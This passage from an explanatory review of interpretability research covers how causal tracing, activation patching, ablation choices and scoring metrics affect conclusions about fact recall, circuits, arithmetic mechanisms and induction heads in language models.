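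Eight prompts negated the fact, such as "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of". The model's continuation, "medicine", counted as correct because it matched the stored answer. Such errors are too rare to affect an average much, but they show that a matching word does not prove the model recalled the fact.

### What each scenario shows inside the model

The earlier experiments were then repeated on each scenario separately. The table combines results from causal tracing and attention knockout, which blocks attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt. The percentages are approximate peak reductions in the probability of GPT-2 XL's prediction.

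| Scenario | Where restoring a state helped most | Subject blocked | Rest of the prompt blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact recall | Middle MLP layers at the subject's last token | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the last token of the prompt | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic | No decisive position | Little or none | 20% |
| Generic text | Late layers at the last token of the prompt | 7% | 50% |

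Exact recall supports the earlier account of middle MLP layers more clearly than the original prompts did. Blocking the subject reduced the probability by up to 80%, compared with 60% in Geva and colleagues' experiments. The relation seemed less important than in those experiments, perhaps because their prompts included guesses. Causal tracing on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

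Both experiments suggest that guesswork depends on late layers at the last token, where the model seems to combine the subject with the relation to favor an answer. The evidence for heuristics is less direct. Causal tracing found no decisive position, but Saynova and colleagues found that the components whose output already favored the final prediction were mainly MLP layers at the last token.

Blocking the subject also affected the two main kinds of heuristic differently. It made the answer more probable when the wording suggested it, which makes sense because the subject contributed nothing useful. The probability fell only slightly when the name suggested the answer. This is puzzling because the model has to read a Japanese-sounding name to infer Japan from it. The researchers blocked only a few layers at a time, so the information may have passed through others, but they don't explain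 the small effect.

To test the effect of not separating the scenarios, Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on a mixture of 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses. The average pointed to the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, as in the original study, even though 67% of the prompts did not show this pattern when tested separately. The experiment shows that an average can look like evidence of recall when most of the prompts involve something else, but Saynova and colleagues don't claim that the original result came from such a mixture.

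Confident predictions can also dominate the average because causal tracing normally measures effects in percentage points of probability. Suppose that restoring a state recovers half of the probability that the noise removed. If the noise lowered the answer's probability from 80% to 10%, the measured effect is 35 points. If it lowered the probability from 6% to 2%, the effect is only 2 points. Dividing each effect by the total drop in probability gives every prompt equal weight. This weakened the peak for the mixture but did not remove it.

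Probability could also account for some of the differences between scenarios. The main results used each scenario's most probable predictions, and the last token mattered more among the least probable ones. The scenarios also differ in familiarity, since the exact-recall prompts are about popular subjects and the heuristic prompts are about subjects that don't exist. A small classifier could identify the scenario from the causal-tracing results 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but it may partly have been detecting whether the model had seen the name before. The experiments therefore show that the groups differ inside the model, but they can't show whether the model recalls a fact about a well-known person or guesses it from the name when the name hints at the answer.

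### The same fact in several formats

Even when a model has learned a fact, it may not be able to use it in every kind of question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether models behave like a database, which looks up the same record however someone asks for it. They used 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments, each in six formats:

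| Format | Example | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | The capital city of France is | Paris |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | Paris |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | Paris |
| Multiple choice | What is the capital city of France? 1) Paris 2) Hanoi 3) Brasília 4) Sofia | 1 |
| Negative multiple choice | What is NOT the capital city of France? 1) Dublin 2) Paris | 1 |
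| Verification | The capital city of France is Paris. True or false? | True |

If every format draws on the same stored fact, a model that can retrieve the fact in one format should be able to retrieve it in any other format it can handle. Elhelo and colleagues tested this on 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. They expected that

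E(fact, format) ≤ max(E(fact, any other format), E(format))

Here E(fact, format) is the first version that reliably retrieves the fact in that format, and E(format) is the first that reliably retrieves at least a quarter of all the facts in that format. OLMo could handle fill-in-the-blank prompts after 70,000 training steps and multiple choice after 99,000. It should have been able to choose Paris from a list by step 99,000 if it first filled in "Paris" at step 80,000, or by step 120,000 if it first filled in "Paris" then.

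"Reliably" meant an average score above 0.6 across ten wordings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is certainty. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of 60% for an open question, 70% for multiple choice and 80% for verification. The researchers left out pairs of fact and format that could not test the prediction, including failures where the model had meanwhile lost the fact in the other formats. This last exclusion favors the idea of a shared store, but 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs still violated the prediction. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%, or 33.5% with a stricter threshold of 0.8.

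These violations don't by themselves show that the model stores separate copies of a fact. A model that has only partly learned France's capital could reject Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia before it could produce "Paris" unaided. The results partly fit this explanation. Excluding verification, facts that had appeared in multiple choice or negative multiple choice appeared on time in another format in only 3% to 42% of cases. Elhelo and colleagues agree that these two multiple-choice formats require less knowledge.

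But partial learning is a weaker explanation when the model can already produce the answer. Facts that had appeared in completion, fill-in-the-blank or open questions still failed to appear on time in other formats in 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. This range again excludes verification.

A statistical test on the same model also found that some facts were easier in particular formats. If difficulty depended only on the fact and the format separately, their effects on log-probability should add up. In the final model, the fact explained 35% of the variation, the format 3%, and the particular combination of the two another 23%. Differences in wording within a format explained the remaining 39%, so rephrasing a question affected the answer more than these combinations did.

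### Isolating parameters for one fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for parts of the model that support a fact in one format but not in others. They used four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each fact and format, they trained a mask, a set of on-off switches for the model's attention heads and MLP neurons. Training left the model itself unchanged and adjusted only the switches, to meet four goals:

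- **Necessity:** setting the selected components to zero should reduce the answer's probability to chance.
- **Sufficiency:** when placeholder letters replace "France" in the prompt, patching in the selected components' original activations should restore the answer.
- **Specificity:** neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats.
- **Sparsity:** the mask should select as few components as possible.

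The researchers tested the masks on wordings they had not used in training. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, ablating the selected components reduced accuracy on the target fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Patching recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing.

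Elhelo and colleagues had prevented masks for different formats from sharing components, which might have forced the separation. But when they removed this restriction, the masks worked about as well and still had little in common. On average, two masks for the same fact shared 5% of the neurons that either one contained, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers.

These results show that a model contains small groups of components that can affect one fact in one format while leaving the rest nearly intact. They don't show that the model normally relies on those components alone, because training penalized any mask that affected other formats. If a shared store existed, the search would have avoided it. Suppose, for example, that an answer needs 5 units of support. A shared store supplies 4 in every format, and a separate group of neurons for each format supplies 2 more.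 Removing the group for open questions leaves 4 units there, too few for the right answer, while the other formats still have 6. The search would find a different group for each format, even though the shared store supplied most of the support.

The sufficiency test makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Patching the selected components often restored the answer even without the country's name in the prompt. But competing answers may have less support in that case, so a smaller effect from patching might be enough to restore the correct one.

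Elhelo and colleagues argue that a shared store with separate output circuits would not fit their results. Removing the store should damage a fact in every format, and removing an output circuit should damage every fact in one format. This is a good reason to think that the selected components are neither a shared store nor an output circuit, but it can't rule out a shared store elsewhere in the model. Elhelo and colleagues also caution that other parameters may contribute to the fact and that they don't know how many groups of components could support it.

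They suggest repeating the search for the same fact and format while excluding the components already found. If the second search produced an equally good mask, the lack of overlap between formats would mean less, because masks for the same format would also have little overlap. Researchers could also train separate masks for two sets of wordings in a single format. If those masks separated just as cleanly, the separation might come from the search and not from how the model organizes facts.

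### When the model reasons before answering

If a model uses different components for different formats, writing out some reasoning might let it use several of them. For example, it could answer a multiple-choice question by first writing "The capital of France is Paris" and then picking the matching option. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by ablating the same components while the model either answered directly or reasoned step by step. The table shows how much Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell on questions about landmarks.

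| Components ablated | Direct answer | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those for the format being tested | 20% to 72% | 12% to 30% |
| Those for another format, choosing the most damaging for each fact | At most 8% | 11% to 31% |

Reasoning made the model less dependent on the components for the question's format, but more vulnerable to losing the components for other formats. The first result is good evidence that the model can reach the answer in another way. Elhelo and colleagues take the second as evidence that it uses the components for other formats to do so.

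The second result has another possible explanation. The masks were trained to preserve direct answers in other formats, but not answers that followed reasoning. The ablation also acts on every word the model writes, so small errors could accumulate over a long answer. Ablating random groups of components of the same size during reasoning would show how much damage to expect from these causes alone.

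### Which facts count as known

These studies used different criteria for deciding that a model knows a fact.

| Study | What the model must do | Main exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact prompts | Answer one wording correctly | None for heuristics |
| PRISM, exact recall | Give the right answer confidently across wordings | Less popular subjects and answers with a detected cue |
| Masks for separate formats | Answer accurately in every format tested | Facts the model misses in any format |

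Each criterion affects what researchers can find inside the model. If one correct answer counts as recall, averaging over the prompts may mix recall with heuristics and guesses. PRISM removes many of those cases, but the facts that remain are popular ones whose answers are hard to infer from the name or wording. The mask experiments use facts that the model gets right in every format, so they can't show how it stores facts that it can retrieve in only some formats.

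Requiring correct answers in every format doesn't rule out heuristics either. A model can often work out a country's official language from its name, as with Japan and Japanese. A mask for such a fact might isolate the components that turn "Japan" into "Japanese" rather than those that recall a stored fact about Japan. Researchers could check this by training masks only on facts that pass PRISM's tests and comparing them with masks for invented countries whose names suggest a language.

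## How the contrast prompt, the intervention and the score affect the result

Even after choosing a model and a set of prompts, researchers have to decide how to disturb the model and how to measure the effect. Meng and colleagues, for example, traced facts to middle MLP layers by adding random noise to the subject's name, restoring several neighboring MLP layers at once and measuring the probability of the answer. Each choice had reasonable alternatives, some of which would have made the result look quite different.

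### What a contrast prompt isolates

There are several ways to make a contrast prompt for the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Change | Contrast prompt | What the change removes or alters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the repeated name | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name occurs twice, and so which is correct |
| Replace the first two names | When Anna and Tom went to the store, John gave a drink to | The two candidates and the repetition |
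| Use three unrelated names | When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to | All the original names and the repetition |
| Add noise to the second "John" | When Mary and John went to the store, [noise] gave a drink to | The repetition, and any readable word in that position |

Swapping the repeated name leaves both candidates in the prompt, so patching traces the signal that determines which one the model chooses. Replacing the first two names shows where the model handles the names themselves. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, when they changed only the second "John". When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three name movers.

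They also compared swapping the repeated name with adding noise to it. These are the heads each method detected in GPT-2 small, using probability as the score. (Zhang and Nanda counted fewer duplicate-token and induction heads than the full circuit contains.)

| Type of head | Swapped name | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
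| Negative name mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

All of these heads belong to the known circuit, but both methods miss much of it. Noise also made one duplicate-token head appear to hurt performance, although that head normally helps by signaling the repetition.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information, because such inputs don't appear in its training data. On ordinary sentences, the name movers place 58% of their attention on the right name. After a swap they do the same with the new right name, but after noise they attend almost equally to the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to use a real sentence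 as the contrast instead of noise.

For fact recall, the choice between adding noise to the subject and replacing it with a similar one affected the main finding. Zhang and Nanda patched five neighboring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. With noise, they found the clear peak in the middle layers that Meng and colleagues had reported. With a replacement, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak almost disappeared. When they varied the number of layers patched at a time, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a replacement.

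This doesn't show that the original peak was an artifact. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that noise exaggerates effects in general, and on some arithmetic tasks the replacement method gave the sharper peak. Noise also removes what the two landmarks have in common, such as being famous buildings in European capitals, so we should expect it to have a larger effect if middle layers supply that information too. Saynova and colleagues later found a clear peak for cases of exact recall, but they also used noise, so their result can't show whether the peak would remain with a different contrast prompt.

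### How the score changes what patching finds

Measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. After the repeated name is swapped, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" an average probability of only 3%, so no head can lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected only if it lowered the probability by at least about 2.7 points. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 2.2 points, so they missed it. With three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" starts at 0.05%, and they detected neither head. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected both heads with it in each case.

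The score also affects which part of a subject's name seems to matter. For fact recall, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects across layers and took the ratio of the subject's last token to its middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token had the larger effect.

| Contrast | Probability | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

One of the main findings of causal tracing was that the last token has a special role. This role is clearest when the score is probability, and it reverses when noise is used with logit difference as the score.

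Patching several layers together also sharpens the peak. When noise was used to corrupt the prompt and probability was used as the score, as in Meng and colleagues' work, patching 3, 5 or 10 MLP layers at once gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the one from patching the same layers separately and adding the effects. The layers may perform a computation together that none can perform alone, or patching them together may keep corrupted information from passing through the group. In either case, the effect is that of the whole group, not just the layer at its center. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first, making the contrast prompt by swapping in a similar subject or name, and measuring the logit difference.

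### Ablating heads or connections

To test a whole circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it with zeros (zero ablation), averages across prompts (mean ablation) or values from another prompt (resample ablation). Mean and resample ablation keep what the prompts have in common, which zero ablation removes, but resample ablation can also bring in information that favors a different answer.

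Researchers also have to choose whether to ablate nodes, which are whole components, or edges, which are the connections between them. Suppose a circuit includes the path from head P to head Q but not the path from P to head R. If researchers ablate only nodes, P stays intact and R still receives its output. If they ablate edges, they can replace P's output where R reads it and leave it unchanged for Q. The second test matches the proposed circuit more closely.

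In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared seven earlier studies, found that no two had used the same procedure, and then tested published circuits with different procedures. For the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes by replacing their activations with averages, and reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Using resampled activations gave lower scores than using averages, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

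The circuit specifies both connections and token positions, so the test that best matches it ablates connections and treats each position separately. The median score in that test was well over 100%, so the circuit usually favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who had seen such scores might have included different connections and arrived at a different algorithm.

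The score also depends on whether the researcher averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if the researcher averages first. If she divides first, the two prompts score 75% and 200%, and the average is 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues divided first and got substantially higher scores for the same circuit, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. Such values can arise when the model's logits for the two names are nearly equal, because the divisor is then close to zero. Even without these outliers, scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a circuit with a good average score can still differ from the model on many sentences.

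Two other circuits were sensitive to the procedure. One predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, this circuit did much better with averages than with resampling. The other recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Its accuracy was 0% with resampling, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model toward the wrong answer. It did far better with averages, though even a fully ablated model got about a third of the answers right by chance. The researchers who found this circuit were trying to locate where the model looks up the sport, so the low score doesn't refute their conclusion.

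The choice of ablation can change which connections count as part of a circuit, even when the model's program is known. Miller and colleagues used a model built with Tracr, a tool that translates programs into transformer weights. The model computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input of a given length. Setting this connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with the one from another input of the same length (resampling) has no effect. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

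In earlier tests, three automated methods based on resampling failed to fully recover a correct circuit that had been defined by zero ablation. All three found it perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the methods and the circuit, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the IOI task, zero ablation suits researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 predict a name at all, while mean ablation suits those who want to know how it chooses between the names.

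### Patching a single direction

The output of one component can carry several kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in it. If a is the activation on the current prompt, a′ is the activation on another prompt and v is a direction of length 1, then

patched activation = a + (v · a′ − v · a) v

Patching along a direction v replaces the first activation's component along v with the second's and leaves the rest of the first activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a path the model doesn't normally use.

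They illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x), and then outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output always equals x. The first number has no effect on it, and the second is dormant, meaning that it never varies but would affect the output if it did. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5:

- **Patching the third number** gives (1, 0, 5), so the output is 5.
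- **Patching the direction halfway between the first two numbers** adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Both patches make the network behave as if the input had been 5, but only the first follows the path the network uses. The second activates the dormant number using a difference that normally has no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which later did best at locating variables in the MIB benchmark, to find a direction that represents whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, which should make the model give the wrong name.

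| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

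Patching the learned direction in the MLP layer seems to remove nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthens that preference. Most of the direction's effect depends on a part of it that, on its own, doesn't change the layer's output. The layer turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part of the direction made little difference.

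In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later components ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually include some of that variation. In the tiny network, the third number carries the input, so its direction is the right one. But if we remove the part of that direction that the output ignores, (0, 0.4, 0.2) remains. Patching along this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the right direction would count as an illusion by this test.

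The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the patching formula requires a direction of length 1 and the remaining direction is shorter. If we rescale the remaining direction to length 1, the patch gives 5, the correct value. However, the patch also gives 5 if we rescale the misleading direction. The tiny network is therefore too simple to show whether the test can separate faithful directions from misleading ones.

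Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to the score, which is that a patch can remove about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. This happens, for example, if a model prefers one name by 50.5% to 49.5% and the patch changes this to 50.25% to 49.75%. They judge a patch by how often it produces the expected answer, and regard a rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one decision, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

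The two groups agree on most measurements. Wu and colleagues also found that patching changed the answer about 4% of the time in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. A researcher who saw only the 46.7% could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the MLP layer, but checking the share of changed answers or patching the whole layer would give them reason to doubt it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, which all information at a position must pass through, and checking learned directions with further experiments.

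The effect was stronger for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one particular answer. This is a good reason to test directions on new facts and to distrust a large effect on a single pair.

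### Locating a fact and editing it

Changing a model's weights can also activate a dormant path. Makelov and colleagues showed that the edits Meng and colleagues used to change facts are nearly equivalent to interventions on a single direction in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the interventions almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

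This may explain an earlier result from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which examined 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J completed correctly. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should succeed more often in layers where tracing found a strong effect for that fact.

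An edit's success was measured as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. For example, raising the probability from 20% to 80% gains 60 of a possible 80 percentage points, a score of 0.75. In layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

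Edits scored 99% on average in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But these near-perfect scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion with other models, datasets, editing methods and measures of success.

One reply is that tracing measures which activations help restore an answer the model already gives, whereas editing tests where a change to the weights can produce a new one. Makelov and colleagues similarly argue that activating a dormant path is not a flaw in an edit, because an edit is supposed to change how the model works. But the edit's success does not show that the layer stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues accept causal tracing as a reasonable way to study where models store facts, and reject it only as a guide to which layer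 to edit.

They tested whether tracing would predict editing success better if the two methods addressed more similar questions. In one version, they edited the model to give the correct answer when noise hid the subject, which is much closer to what tracing measures. Tracing effects then predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor. The difference between the questions therefore explains only part of the mismatch. The result clearly undermines the use of a successful edit as evidence for where a fact was stored.

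### What a study has to report

More recent work has not settled on a single correct procedure. MIB makes results comparable by giving all methods the same contrast prompts and scores, but other studies still use their own interventions, from patching the residual stream to setting components to zero. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe growing calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable.

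To reproduce a score, a reader needs to know much more than the name of the task and the circuit. For the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI, that would include at least these choices:

| Choice | What they used |
| --- | --- |
| Contrast prompts | The same templates with three unrelated names, about seven prompts per template |
| Unit of ablation | Whole attention heads, not the connections between them |
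| Replacement value | The head's average over the contrast prompts, calculated separately for each position |
| Positions | Heads in the circuit stayed intact only at the positions the circuit specifies |
| Direction of the test | Run the original sentence and ablate everything outside the circuit |
| Score | The circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's |

Studies should also report how the score varies between prompts and how large the circuit is. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly toward 1 as the circuits included more features. Studies that patch several layers should report how many they changed together. Studies that patch a learned direction should report which prompts they used for training and testing, how often the patch changed the answer, and what happened when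 they patched the whole component.

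## Whether the same mechanisms operate in large models and ordinary text

Even a carefully measured circuit describes only one model on one set of prompts. To test whether larger models use the same mechanisms on ordinary text, researchers have searched pretrained models for two of the best-understood ones, the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition and the induction head. They found recognizable versions of both, along with other mechanisms that the simple tasks had not revealed.

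### Numbers on a helix

The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied placed numbers on circles, which suits addition modulo 113 because the numbers wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also found circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B, even though ordinary sums don't wrap around and so give a model trained on web text no obvious reason to use them. These models correctly added between 77% and 98% of pairs of numbers below 100.

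They ran the numbers from 0 to 360 through GPT-J and looked for patterns in its vectors that repeat at regular intervals. Strong patterns repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. For numbers below 100, the vectors also had a component that grew steadily with the number. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which every tenth step is directly above the one ten steps below. With several circles, the formula is

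helix(a) = C × [a, then cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets hold nine numbers, and the matrix C turns them into a vector of the model's dimension. Adding two numbers then means adding their fractions of a turn on each circle, as in this example for 27 + 38 = 65.

| Period | Position of 27 | Position of 38 | Total | Position of 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
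| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Once we drop whole turns, the total on each circle matches the position of 65. All four circles put 165 in the same place as 65, so the line is useful for telling the two numbers apart.

The model might not use these patterns when it adds, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether it does. In a prompt such as 52 + 38, they replaced the vector for 52 with a fitted vector for 27 and measured how much the logit of 65 rose. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J at the layer where each replacement worked best.

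| Replacement | Rise in the right answer's logit |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own vector for the number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix did better than nine directions chosen to summarize the vectors without assuming any shape, which is good evidence that the model uses the circles. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting the helix, the fit no longer worked. But the helix did worse than the nine directions for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so it does not completely describe how the model represents numbers.

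In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the helix for the sum compelling evidence that all three models use the clock algorithm. But they could not isolate the step that turns the sines and cosines of two numbers into those of their sum. That step distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, which also uses circles. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. The evidence for how the models represent numbers is therefore stronger than the evidence for how they add them.

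### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers are enough for most of the performance.

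Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For "226 − 68 =", one active neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Their contributions add up to favor 158, although no single neuron identifies it, much as partial answers combine in the additive account of fact recall. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums.

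The researchers assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic, then tested the types by ablation. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on matching prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Removing neurons whose patterns matched a particular prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose patterns did not match it. These tests show that the neurons matter for the prompts they respond to, but the researchers defined the types by looking at activation patterns.

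The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A neuron that responds to even numbers has a period of 2, and one that responds to results ending in 8 has a period of 10. A neuron that responds to a range of results could be responding to the helix's linear component or its largest circle. MLP layers that use a helix could therefore contain many neurons that look like separate heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall with the same periods as the helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features, but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

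They also argue that a robust algorithm would not make the mistakes these models make. That is weak evidence against the clock algorithm, because a model that applied it to imprecise numbers would also make mistakes. They found better evidence for heuristics in neurons that often fail to respond to some prompts matching their pattern. They had expected the model to fail on prompts with too few matching neurons, but in a sample of 100 prompts the failures had more matching neurons on average, though these neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer.

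Both studies used models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time, such as Gemma 2, must combine the digits somehow, and might add numbers more like people do on paper.

### Addition outside arithmetic problems

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, circuit tracing, describes the model's activity in terms of features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can often interpret, and traces how features affect one another. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that computes its last digit.

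Each path needs to produce only part of the answer. If the first narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second establishes that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95. The second path includes features that act like entries in an addition table, responding when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These two roles resemble those in the helix, where the line represents size and the circle with a period of 10 represents the last digit. They also resemble the heuristics, where some neurons respond to ranges and others to remainders.

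Lindsey and colleagues also found that features from the addition problem were active in text that contains no explicit sum. For example, predicting the year of publication in an academic citation can require adding the volume number to the year the journal began. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in such a case, although the text had no plus sign and did not state the journal's first year. This is some of the most direct evidence that a mechanism found on an artificial task also operates in ordinary text, but it comes from selected examples, so it doesn't show how often the model uses these features outside explicit arithmetic. Anthropic also cautions that the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

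The table compares these findings with the account from the small model.

| Small model trained on modular addition | Pretrained models |
| --- | --- |
| Represents numbers on circles | Also represent numbers on circles, together with a line for size |
| Uses periods between about 2.2 and 8.1, unrelated to decimal digits | Use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
| Combines sines and cosines to add the angles | May do the same, but researchers have not isolated the step |
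| Relies on one algorithm for nearly all its performance | Combine many partial contributions, including rough estimates |

The circular representations of numbers carry over best to large models. Their periods seem to depend on the training data, since models trained on decimal numbers use periods that fit decimal digits.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

For induction heads, the main question is how much they contribute to in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability on ordinary text:

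in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

For example, if the average loss falls from 3.0 at the 50th token to 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the additional text.

Olsson and colleagues calculated the in-context learning score throughout training. In a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads formed and the score improved sharply. Something else could have caused both changes, so they altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They let the key at each position include information from the previous token, which normally requires a head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning that they otherwise never acquired, and deeper models developed it earlier. Barez and colleagues point out that this supports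 a stronger claim than ablation does. Ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it then, not that the formation of such heads produced the ability.

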